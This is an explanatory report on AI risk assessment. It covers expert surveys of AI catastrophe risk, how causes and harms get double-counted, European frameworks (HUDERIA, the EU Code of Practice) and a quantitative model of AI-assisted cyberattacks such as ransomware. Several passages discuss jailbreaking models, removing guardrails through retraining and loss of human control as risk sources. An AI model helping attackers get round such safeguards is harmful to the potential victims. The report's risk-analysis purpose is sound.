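Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8 per cent of experts selected weapons and cyberattacks, more than selected any other risk.

The 21 per cent figure covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for separate estimates. It therefore combines different kinds of harm. Cyberattacks that cost $100 billion would qualify as catastrophic even if nobody died, whereas an expert thinking about a pandemic would probably have had deaths in mind.

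The figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that they recruited specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and the intervals are so wide that the order of the top three means very little.

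The definition of competitive dynamics that the experts read describes a risk factor, in which developers or states race to deploy AI, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, likewise calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Kristin Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Only 1 per cent of the repository's entries concern competitive dynamics, yet the experts gave it the same mean severity as weapons and cyberattacks. How often a risk appears in the database is therefore a poor guide to how much it worries experts.

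### Why the ratings cannot be added

A race between companies causes harm only through its consequences. An expert who gives it a one-in-six chance of causing catastrophe must be imagining one of these, such as a developer releasing a poorly guarded model that criminals then use to attack power grids and cause a blackout. An expert who rates weapons and cyberattacks may be imagining the same blackout. If so, both ratings include the expected damage from it, and anyone who adds them counts that damage twice.

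Eighteen risks that each have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe add up to at least 180 per cent. That total could be the expected number of catastrophes, 1.8 or more, but only if each catastrophe belonged to a single category. It can't be the probability that some catastrophe happens, because it exceeds 100 per cent.

The chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5 to 59.1 per cent, even counting only three categories: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. The upper figure is the sum of the three estimates, and assumes that no two of these catastrophes could happen together. The lower figure is the estimate for dangerous capabilities alone, and assumes that every catastrophe in the other two categories would also involve them. If the three were independent, the chance would be about 48 per cent. Saeri and colleagues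 did not ask about joint probabilities and warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated, so their data do not show where in this range the chance lies.

The MIT AI Risk Repository also notes the overlap between its categories. Its "weapons and cyberattacks" category covers people deliberately using AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own misaligned goals. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

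The severity scores also cannot be meaningfully added together. In money terms, "substantial" harm on the study's scale runs from $1 million to $100 million and "severe" harm from $100 million to $10 billion, so one step can mean a hundredfold difference in damage. Two risks that each score 3 therefore do not amount to one that scores 6, even if they share no causes.

### In defence of a mixed list

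People can use the repository without adding up its entries. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, names uses that include finding relevant risks and helping to develop research, audits and policy, none of which requires a total. An auditor who looks only at harms might check whether a model can write malicious software but not whether commercial pressure has shortened its safety tests. A list of both causes and harms is more useful to that auditor than a tidier list of only one.

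The source documents support this defence. Slattery and colleagues found that they mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and that the most complete covered 19. Someone who relied on a typical published list would therefore have missed two thirds of the subdomains. Removing every entry that might be a cause would also require deciding which harm to assess, because whether an entry counts as a cause depends on the harm, and users of a general catalogue are concerned with different harms.

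The defence works for finding risks but is weaker for deciding how much to spend on each, which is one purpose of the expert study. To support the need to prioritise, Saeri and colleagues cite guidance that organisations should allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. A company that divided its safety budget among the 24 categories in proportion to their ratings would in effect be adding the ratings up. Harms with several listed causes would then receive money under several categories, while a harm whose causes nobody had listed would receive only one share.

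This may sometimes give a sensible result, since money spent on a common cause can prevent several harms. But the size of the share would depend on how a taxonomy happens to divide the subject, not on how much harm the money would prevent.

### Adding arrows between the entries

One remedy is to keep all the entries, draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, and count damage only at the entry where the harm occurs. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a risk register lists competitive pressure, weak guardrails and cyberattacks. Expected damage from cyberattacks is $100 million a year, and strong guardrails would prevent $40 million of it. Without competitive pressure, the damage would be $30 million lower, $20 million because developers would build better guardrails and $10 million because they would check new accounts more carefully.

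| Entry | Damage in a flat list | Damage with arrows | Arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | $30 million | none of its own | weak guardrails, poor account checks |
| Weak guardrails | $40 million | none of its own | cyberattacks |
| Poor account checks | not listed | none of its own | cyberattacks |
| Cyberattacks | $100 million | $100 million | |
| Total | $170 million | $100 million | |

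The flat list exaggerates the damage by $70 million because it counts the $40 million and the $30 million as further damage. With arrows, those figures are still useful as measures of each factor's contribution, by Ord's measure. To draw the arrows, the assessor also has to add poor account checks, which the original list left out.

The arrows also show how much two overlapping remedies save together. Suppose a government both strengthens the guardrails and ends the competitive pressure, and that the effects of guardrails and account checks add. Stronger guardrails save $40 million, which already includes the $20 million that competition had caused by weakening them. Ending the pressure then saves only the $10 million from better account checks. Together the two measures save $50 million, while a reader of the flat list would expect $70 million.

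Even with arrows, an assessor has to decide where to record a loss when two harms overlap without either causing the other. For example, a break-in to steal bank details is both a cyberattack and part of a fraud. Each arrow is also a claim about cause and effect that needs evidence. The 1,725 entries allow nearly three million arrows, and even the 24 subdomains allow 552. An assessor concerned with cyberattacks can leave most of them out, because only the arrows on a path to a cyberattack affect the answer.

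## Two official frameworks that turn risk factors into duties

After tracing the causes of a harm, an assessor must decide who should act on each one and how. Two European frameworks set rules for this. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote one for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. That framework covers particular uses of AI, such as a tool that helps decide who receives welfare payments. The other is the EU's code of practice for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. It requires every signatory to assess certain harms, including cyberattacks, and separately lists the removal of guardrails as a source of risk.

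### The Turing Institute's questionnaire

In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed that a project team fill in a long questionnaire at the planning stage. The answers shape how the team later consults affected people, assesses impacts in detail, and builds an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the team has met goals such as safety and fairness.

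The first part of the questionnaire has 71 questions about risk factors, which are the conditions in which a team builds and uses the system, such as data quality and the amount of human involvement. The second part lists 40 possible harms to people's rights, including humiliation and loss of life, and the team estimates how likely each one is.

Leslie and colleagues call a factor modifiable if it comes from how people produce and use the AI system. A circumstantial factor comes from the system's technical, social, historical, legal, economic or political surroundings, so the team has less control over it. For a developer worried about cyberattacks, the strength of a model's guardrails would be modifiable, while the number of criminals and the unpatched software in hospitals would be circumstantial.

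Certain answers also trigger one of three grades:

- A prohibitive factor points to possible harm so severe, widespread or irreversible that it outweighs anything the team could do to reduce the risk. The team must take pre-emptive measures.
- A major factor points to a significant risk that the team can reduce to a "tolerable" level.
- A moderate factor points to a risk that the team can make "broadly acceptable".

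These grades combine how much harm a factor could lead to with how far the team can reduce it. Two factors that raise the risk equally could therefore get different grades if only one has a good remedy. Ord's measure is how much risk would disappear if the factor were at its minimum, so it would give both the same value.

For example, Question 2 asks whether the system's sector includes vulnerable groups whom the system may affect significantly or disproportionately. If the team answers yes, the form generates a report that labels this a major circumstantial risk factor. The report directs the team to concentrate on fairness and non-discrimination in its impact assessment, and to make fairness a goal of its assurance case. The team can't remove the groups' vulnerability, so it must find out how the system would affect them and produce evidence that it treats them fairly.

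For each harm in the second part, the form also calculates a risk index:

Risk index = Gravity + Number of people affected + Likelihood

Scores for gravity and likelihood range from 1 to 4, and scores for the number of people affected range from 0.5 to 2. In a sample report, loss of life or serious injury to a person's integrity scores 4 for gravity, 1 for the number of people because the system affects between 10,001 and 100,000, and 2 for likelihood because the harm is "possible". The total of 7 counts as a high risk.

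Assessors more often multiply severity by likelihood. Leslie and colleagues add the scores because their scales are roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. They deliberately give the number of people less weight, adding half a point for roughly every tenfold increase. If a full point of likelihood stood for a factor of ten, then ten times as many people would count about as much as a threefold rise in likelihood, since the square root of ten is about 3.2.

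The number of people is the only factor from the first part that enters the index. A project with ten major risk factors gets the same score as a project with one, unless the team also raises its estimates of likelihood. Leslie and colleagues considered calculating the risk level from sums and combinations of the factors, and suggested this might still be an attractive option. As proposed, the grades determine what the team must examine but don't measure how much each factor contributes to a harm.

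### What the Council of Europe adopted

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains a methodology that the Council's Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025 and a set of supporting questions approved in February 2026. It keeps most of the proposal's structure but drops the rules that turned answers into instructions.

| Proposal of 2021 | Adopted text |
|---|---|
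| Preliminary analysis of risk factors | Kept, as "context-based risk analysis" |
| Consultation with affected people | Kept, but users may decide whether to run it |
| Detailed impact assessment | Kept, mainly for systems with significant risks |
| Assurance case | No longer one of the four main elements; a mitigation plan is the fourth |
| Prohibitive, major and moderate grades | Dropped |
| Modifiable and circumstantial labels | Dropped, though reviews still distinguish choices made in production and use from changes in the outside world |
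| Risk index | Dropped; users choose their own method |
| Automatic report | Dropped, though the questions may later become an interactive tool |

The Council of Europe's methodology keeps a revised version of the question about vulnerable groups. The proposal's report told the team to "make sure" to focus on fairness and non-discrimination, whereas the Council of Europe suggests that users "consider" focusing on equality and non-discrimination. A team can still act on its answer, but the methodology does not require it to.

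The proposal's loose definition of a risk factor also remains in place. A factor only has to correlate with a higher chance of harm, not cause it, so the list includes markers as well as causes. For example, one factor is whether a sector is extensively regulated, because regulation may be a sign that mistakes there have serious consequences. A bank's tool for predicting loan defaults would have this factor, but repealing banking law wouldn't make the tool safer. A team drawing up a mitigation plan therefore has to work out which of its factors are causes.

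The list treats missing safeguards much as the standard example treats weak guardrails. The Council explains that testing and validation are control measures, but that their absence or inadequacy is "a key risk factor". Another entry covers the motives and opportunities a system gives malicious actors to break into it or misuse it.

The risk factors also include misuse itself. This is consistent with the Council's purpose of preventing violations of human rights and damage to democracy and the rule of law.

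### Four harms and 37 sources in the EU Code

Independent experts drafted the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report, also chaired one of the working groups. The chapter is for companies whose models have "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the models they had in mind in 2025.

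Every signatory must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The definition includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the damage they could do, which is close to uplift.

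A separate list gives 37 possible sources of these risks, and signatories may add others. The European Commission defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination with other factors. The sources fall under three headings:

- Model capabilities are what a model can do. The 14 entries include offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous operation and the use of software tools.
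- Model propensities are how a model tends to behave. The 10 entries include lawlessness, unreliability and a tendency to use its capabilities in harmful ways.
- Model affordances and other sources cover the model's configuration and surroundings. The 13 entries include the way a company releases the model, how easily someone could steal it and how many people use it.

Weak guardrails come under the third heading, as "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", which is narrower than the everyday meaning of weak guardrails. It clearly covers retraining a model until it stops refusing, and probably also getting round a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt. It fits less well if the developer never installed guardrails, because there are none to remove, but a signatory could still record that weakness as a separate source of risk.

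The list also covers attackers and their targets, which are mostly missing from the factor lists in the UK paper and the international reports. One entry is the balance between offence and defence, including the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Another is the vulnerability of the environment the model may affect. The examples are social and ecological, but the wording seems broad enough to include a hospital's unpatched servers. A signatory that followed the list would therefore have to consider how many people might attempt an attack, as well as how many its safeguards would stop.

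### A cyber-capable model goes through the Code

Suppose a company plans to sell online access to a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Before the release, the company has to identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce any that are not.

Four risks are included automatically, so the company must include cyber offence even if it believes its guardrails are excellent. For any other risk, such as damage to public mental health, it would analyse the risk's nature and sources and then decide whether to treat it as systemic. The company also writes scenarios for each risk. One might describe a gang that tricks the model into planning attacks on a chain of hospitals, and another a thief who copies the model and removes its refusals.

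In the analysis, the company gathers outside information, such as records of past attacks and the capabilities of rival models, and tests its own model. It then does the risk modelling by specifying the pathways through which the model could lead to a large cyberattack, and it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be numerical, such as a range of percentages and a range of losses in euros, or a label such as "moderate".

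The company's report to the EU's AI Office must compare the model's risk when safety and security measures are in place with its risk when "fully elicited", meaning after testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. Numerical estimates of both risks could give readers a rough idea of how much harm the measures prevent, but readers learn very little about this if both risks are just labelled "high".

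To decide whether cyber risk is acceptable, the company must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and it may add other measures, such as risk estimates. Its safety framework also describes the protections that a model in each tier would need. The tier depends mainly on the model's capability, which is one source of the harm, cyber offence. Capability is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't show how many people would try to misuse the model.

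The company also has to leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model's capabilities improve or somebody gets around the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company can't go ahead as planned. It must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment. Possible protections include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first.

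Two of the sources set explicit requirements. Guardrails and other safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaks and retraining. The company must also protect the model from theft by insiders and outsiders, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It must plan for government-backed attackers only if it expects them.

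A company does not have to meet the theft requirements if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This follows the logic of marginal risk, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the exemption refers to "capabilities" in general, and a model could be worse than the free one at most tasks and still be better at hacking.

Most of the other sources are evidence for the assessment and have no separate requirement. For example, having many users doesn't breach the Code, but it may raise the estimated harm enough to make the risk unacceptable. The duties to estimate a risk and to decide whether to accept it apply to cyber offence as a whole.

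After the release, the company keeps monitoring the model, and may do so by watching criminal software and public forums for signs of misuse. If the model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must send an initial report within two days of learning that the model was involved. For other serious cybersecurity breaches, it has five days. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must send a final report with a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. These reports could provide evidence of how often weak safeguards contribute to attacks, but only for incidents where the company learns that its model was involved.

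### Who assesses, and what they can control

Both frameworks rely on self-assessment. Under the Council's methodology, the assessor may be a public authority or a company that builds or uses a particular system. Under the Code, the assessor is the company that makes the underlying model. A company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in finding its risk acceptable.

The Code has more checks against this. The company sends its report to the AI Office by the time of release. In some cases, it can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days after release. The report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. After release, independent evaluators normally get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures. The Council recommends consulting affected people and outside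 experts where appropriate but leaves the arrangements to the users of its methodology.

Neither framework assigns numerical weights to risk factors. The proposal's grades came closest, but the Council dropped them. The Code singles out capability in its tiers but doesn't rank the 37 sources, so their relative importance depends on each company's risk model. Two companies with similar AI models could reasonably disagree about whether to spend more on guardrails or on preventing theft.

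Some of the sources are also beyond a company's power to change. The proposal's labels help here, even though the Code doesn't use them.

| Source of risk | Who has most control | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of guardrails | The company, until it publishes the model's parameters | Strengthen refusals and filters |
| Theft of the model | The company | Guard against outsiders and insiders |
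| Number of users | The company and its customers | Expand access gradually |
| Number and motives of attackers | Attackers and the police | Vet users and close suspicious accounts |
| Unpatched software | Hospitals and other possible targets | Give defenders tools, or delay the release |

The table also shows a weakness in the labels. Leslie and colleagues assume that factors inside a project are easier to control than factors outside it, but a company's control can change. Guardrails are modifiable while the model runs on the company's own computers, but once people have downloaded the model, the company can't repair the guardrails on their copies. Conversely, hospitals' poor security is circumstantial, but a company can choose to delay releasing a hacking model until hospitals have had time to repair their software.

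A company must take outside factors into account even if it can't change them. Suppose the number of criminal gangs doubles a year after a model's release, and the expected harm rises above the level the company had called acceptable. Even though the company's guardrails are no weaker, the Code requires it to reassess the risk, and it may have to strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. The Council also recommends reassessment when circumstances change, and its methodology allows a team to decide not to build or use a system at all.

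### Enforcement as of October 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC), the AI Office has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026 and will be able to enforce them for existing models from August 2027.

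The Code is voluntary, so the AI Office enforces the Act rather than the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The signatories have formed a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the Code consistently.

HUDERIA is guidance and has no legal force of its own. Countries that have joined the Council of Europe's convention on AI must still meet the treaty's requirements for managing risk, but they can do so with all of HUDERIA, parts of it or a different method.

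## A numerical model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The EU Code requires companies to work out how their models could lead to a large cyberattack, but it lets them sum up the risk with a word such as "moderate". A team led by the nonprofit SaferAI has tried to express the risk in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly losses from nine types of attack, both without useful AI and with it. Each estimate combines four quantities:

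Expected yearly loss = Number of attackers × Attempts per attacker × Chance of success × Loss per successful attack

This calculation resembles the formula for successful attacks in the first section, with losses added. Murray and colleagues call the four quantities "risk factors". This report has so far used the term for a condition that changes one or more of those quantities, as unpatched software changes the chance of success. Weak guardrails are also such a condition, but the calculation leaves them out because it assumes that attackers already have unrestricted access to AI.

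### Nine attack scenarios

Each scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues combined existing lists of each, then dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking power stations, and those where they expected AI to make little difference.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Smaller companies and regional banks | Deceptive emails and invoice fraud |
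| One to three criminals | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized companies | Stealing passwords to sell |
| Gang of about ten | Banks, shops and telecoms companies | Overloading online services |
| Gang of about ten | Smaller companies | Ransomware |
| Gang of about ten | Large companies | Ransomware |
| Leading cyber institution | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
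| Leading cyber institution | Major electricity company | Sabotage |
| Top state cyber unit | Defence contractor | Espionage |

The sizes of the attacking groups come from a five-level scale by RAND, a US research institute. The group in the middle of the scale has about ten people and $1 million, roughly the kind of group that the EU Code expects companies to prevent from stealing their AI models. Because the team favoured attacks where it expected AI to help, an average over the nine scenarios would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

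Murray and colleagues divide each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or spreading through it. A scenario includes a stage only if failure there would stop the attack. The attacker has to pass every stage, so the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the one before. The calculation doesn't account for stages that partly succeed, as they can in real attacks. For example, a gang might lock only some of a company's files.

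Losses are in US dollars and include only economic harm. If an attack on a hospital killed patients, the calculation would include the cost of restoring the computers but not the deaths.

### From benchmark scores to a range of losses

For attacks without AI, Murray and colleagues relied on police reports, security companies' surveys and past cases, and an outside expert reviewed each scenario. Because almost no such records exist for attacks with AI, the team asked experts to predict attackers' results from an AI system's performance on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of about 40 puzzles from security competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team used a language model to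 rank its tasks.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and each made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. Typically, they had to suppose that an AI system could solve a certain task and all the easier ones, and then estimate the chance that a gang using it would get through a particular stage of the attack. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their estimates in a workshop and made them again.

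Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. The simulated experts also gave estimates for the ransomware scenario so that the team could compare them with the humans'. One human expert checked the simulated experts' estimates for implausible values.

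To use these answers, Murray and colleagues had to decide which tasks current AI could solve, and this is the roughest step in their method. In the best published result on BountyBench, an AI system solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the team credited the system with the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The team acknowledges that the procedure is imperfect and that the result came from an older model, which probably led them to underestimate AI's abilities even in October 2025, when they ran their final simulations.

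The next step turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution, which shows how likely the expert thinks each possible value is. For chances, the team used a type of curve that stays between 0 and 100 per cent. For quantities such as the number of gangs, it used one whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. With a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest of 40, the mean is 13.5. It is above the most likely value because the range extends further upwards than downwards.

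A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates the loss. It repeats this 100,000 times to produce a distribution of possible losses. Each draw uses a single expert because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often, and mixing experts would lose this connection.

Murray and colleagues represent all this as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it, with probabilities attached. The MIT repository lacks such arrows. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also uses Bayesian networks, for deciding how much cyber risk from AI is too much.

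### Ransomware against a smaller company

In the scenario that Murray and colleagues published in most detail, a gang of about ten breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, locks its files and demands money. To estimate how many such gangs exist, they started from about 700 groups and individuals that carry out ransomware attacks and assumed that roughly 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They also assumed that 40 per cent of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both steal data and lock files, and that 29 per cent of those break in the way the scenario describes. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

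The modelers chose a figure of 200 attempts a year after considering three estimates. A gang's working capacity suggested 150, records of past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep a gang together suggested 400. The estimate of 350 assumes that one attempt in ten succeeds, but the scenario's own success rate is lower. At that rate, the same records would imply almost 550 attempts, which is above the range they considered plausible.

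The attack has nine stages at which the gang might fail. The most likely estimates of the chance of passing each stage range from 50 per cent for running software on the company's machines to 90 per cent for gathering its data. Multiplying the nine estimates gives the attack a 6.4 per cent chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. The average ransom is $550,000, but only 30 per cent of victims pay, so ransoms add an average of $165,000 per successful attack. With the loss per successful attack rounded down to $0.8 million, the total is $102 million a year.

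The table compares these figures with the most likely values that the simulated experts gave for attackers with AI. The last column is for an AI system that can solve the hardest tasks the team selected from the two benchmarks. The bottom row is the product of the four values above it, calculated with the unrounded loss. It is a rough guide to size, and Murray and colleagues do not report it.

| | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
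|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Loss per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

In the middle column, the product is about two and a half times as large, although none of the four quantities doubles. Most of the increase comes from the chance of success. The chances at individual stages rise only a little (from 60 to 66 per cent for getting into the network, for example), but the increases at several stages multiply together.

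The full simulation shows how uncertain these totals are. For the AI of October 2025, the most likely yearly loss was $103 million, with a 5 per cent chance that the true figure was below $8.8 million and a 5 per cent chance that it was above $1.75 billion. For the more capable AI, the most likely loss was $196 million, with a corresponding range of $30 million to $2.9 billion that mostly overlaps the first.

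The simulated $103 million and the baseline of $102 million are different kinds of figure, so their closeness does not show that AI makes no difference. The baseline is the product of the most likely values of the separate quantities. When several uncertain quantities are multiplied, the result has a long upper tail, and its most likely value can be well below that product. For a like-for-like comparison, Murray and colleagues use means, which the upper tail pulls upwards.

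The human experts expected much more harm than the simulated ones. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of passing each stage were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of the numbers of attackers, attempts and losses were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiplied, and in some cases the humans expected an increase in total loss more than ten times as large. If the nine human experts are right, the $258 million in the table may be far too low.

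### Which attacks AI helps most

With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose most for the lone amateur who sends deceptive emails, because the simulated experts rated AI as already able to write convincing personal messages and collect information about victims. Murray and colleagues otherwise found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI.

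Estimated losses fell in the espionage scenario and in ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That seems implausible as a lasting effect, since a state's best cyber unit can stop using a tool that hinders it. Murray and colleagues' second explanation is that the simulated experts often chose a narrower and more symmetric range than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same, so at least part of the fall comes from the method.

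Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each of the four quantities contributed to the change. They used Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among its causes so that the shares add up to 100 per cent, whereas contributions under Ord's measure can add up to more. They worked with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, because the model multiplies the quantities. Applied to the rough ransomware figures above, the method assigns about 59 per cent of the increase to the chance of success, 20 per cent to the number of gangs, 13 per cent to the loss per success and 8 per cent to the number of attempts. These shares don't show how much harm would disappear if one quantity went back to its old value, which somebody choosing a safeguard needs to know.

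No single quantity dominated across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts was never the main one. The simulated experts thought more attempts would attract the police and strain a gang's equipment. Murray and colleagues also looked for signs that AI lets attackers move up to larger targets. They found little evidence of this for ransomware, since the number of gangs attacking smaller companies rose while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The evidence was mixed for electricity companies, where more capable AI drew more attackers to large targets but successful attacks increased faster against small ones.

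### Where guardrails would enter the calculation

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing a company's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. They justify this by noting that even leading models can still be jailbroken. The assumption is reasonable for a professional gang with months to work. It is less obviously so for a lone amateur, though guardrails may not stop an amateur's request for a persuasive email anyway, because it looks so ordinary.

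Strengthening an AI model's guardrails would therefore not change any of the results. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version of the numerical model could include guardrails by multiplying by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. They add that robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from a given AI model.

That factor has to multiply the right thing. If it multiplied the whole expected loss, then a 10 per cent chance of access would reduce the rough ransomware figure from $258 million to $26 million, far less than the $104 million that the gangs cause without AI. As in the first section's formula, it should apply only to the increase:

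Expected loss = Loss without AI + Chance of access × (Loss with AI − Loss without AI)

The loss is about $120 million if the chance of access is 10 per cent, and $258 million if access is certain, which is the published assumption.

Even this version treats access as all or nothing, whereas an AI model may refuse to help with one stage and help freely with another. If guardrails blocked all help with getting into the network, running software there and gaining higher privileges, but nothing else, and the number of gangs and attempts stayed the same, the rough figure would fall from $258 million to about $176 million, removing slightly more than half of the increase. Refusing only to help write the ransom demand would make almost no difference. The calculation is already divided into stages, so each could have its own access factor, which would let a developer see which refusals matter most.

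The data would be harder to find. For each type of attacker, the team would need to know how often persistent people get useful help at each stage, how long it takes them, and how many give up. Red teams, which developers employ to attack their own systems, can measure part of this, but they may be more or less skilled than the gang in the scenario. Records of closed accounts cover only the people a company caught. The team would also need to know which other models were available, since an equally capable open-weight model would bring a competent gang's chance of access close to 100 per cent.

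Guardrails fit more naturally into another numerical method. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it if it does, and the probability that harm follows. Guardrails would lower the second of these probabilities. However, Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that span orders of magnitude, so a guardrail that halved the chance of misuse might not move the estimate into a different band.

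### Two approaches without numbers

Goemans and colleagues proposed a template in 2024 for a safety case about cyberattacks. A safety case is an assurance case, like the one in the Turing Institute's proposal, for the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The main claim in this template is that a model cannot give attackers an unacceptable amount of help. To support it, a developer combines threat actors, ways of causing harm and targets into scenarios, much as SaferAI does, and works out what an AI system would have to do in each. The developer then tests the model on tasks that stand in for those abilities. If the model fails even when testers try hard to get its best performance, that is evidence for the claim.

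This argument doesn't depend on guardrails, because a model that can't help an attacker is safe in this respect without them. SaferAI also leaves guardrails out, but because it assumes that they always fail. The template also doesn't require counting criminal gangs. But it stops working once the model passes the tests, and the developer then needs a different argument, such as one about how well the safeguards work.

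Murray and colleagues regard safety cases and their risk modelling method as complementary. A safety case starts with a claim and works down to the evidence, while a risk model follows events in the order they would happen. A developer could use a risk model to show that its safety case does not omit an important type of attack.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the 2025 paper by Chin whose definitions appeared in the first section, is closer to SaferAI's method. It describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, competency and reach, and then traces the steps from a hazard to the harm. An assessor could draw a guardrail in such a pathway between the criminal's request and the model's answer, and add a second route around it for a stolen or open-weight model. The diagram would show why the guardrail might not be enough, but not how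 much of the harm it prevents. Murray and colleagues say that their method differs in dividing pathways into measurable steps. For now, the numerical model can't include guardrails as a qualitative diagram can, although a user of the numbers might assume that they cover everything in the diagram.

### Thin data, disagreement and false precision

Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues list the resulting lack of data among the main limits of their work. In the ransomware scenario, their sources' estimates of the average ransom that companies of all sizes paid in 2024 or early 2025 ranged from $550,000 to $3.9 million. Estimates of the share of attacks that combine data theft with locked files also varied widely. They used a figure of about 40 per cent, although several sources reported data theft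 in more than 80 per cent of ransomware cases. Using 80 per cent instead would double both the estimated number of gangs and the baseline loss.

As a check, the paper scales up the modelled gangs' income to cover everyone who carries out ransomware attacks, which gives $600 million a year, compared with reported ransom payments of $813 million in 2024. The figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the loss in this scenario, and the check doesn't test the estimated effect of AI. It also depends on the model's assumptions about how many criminals there are.

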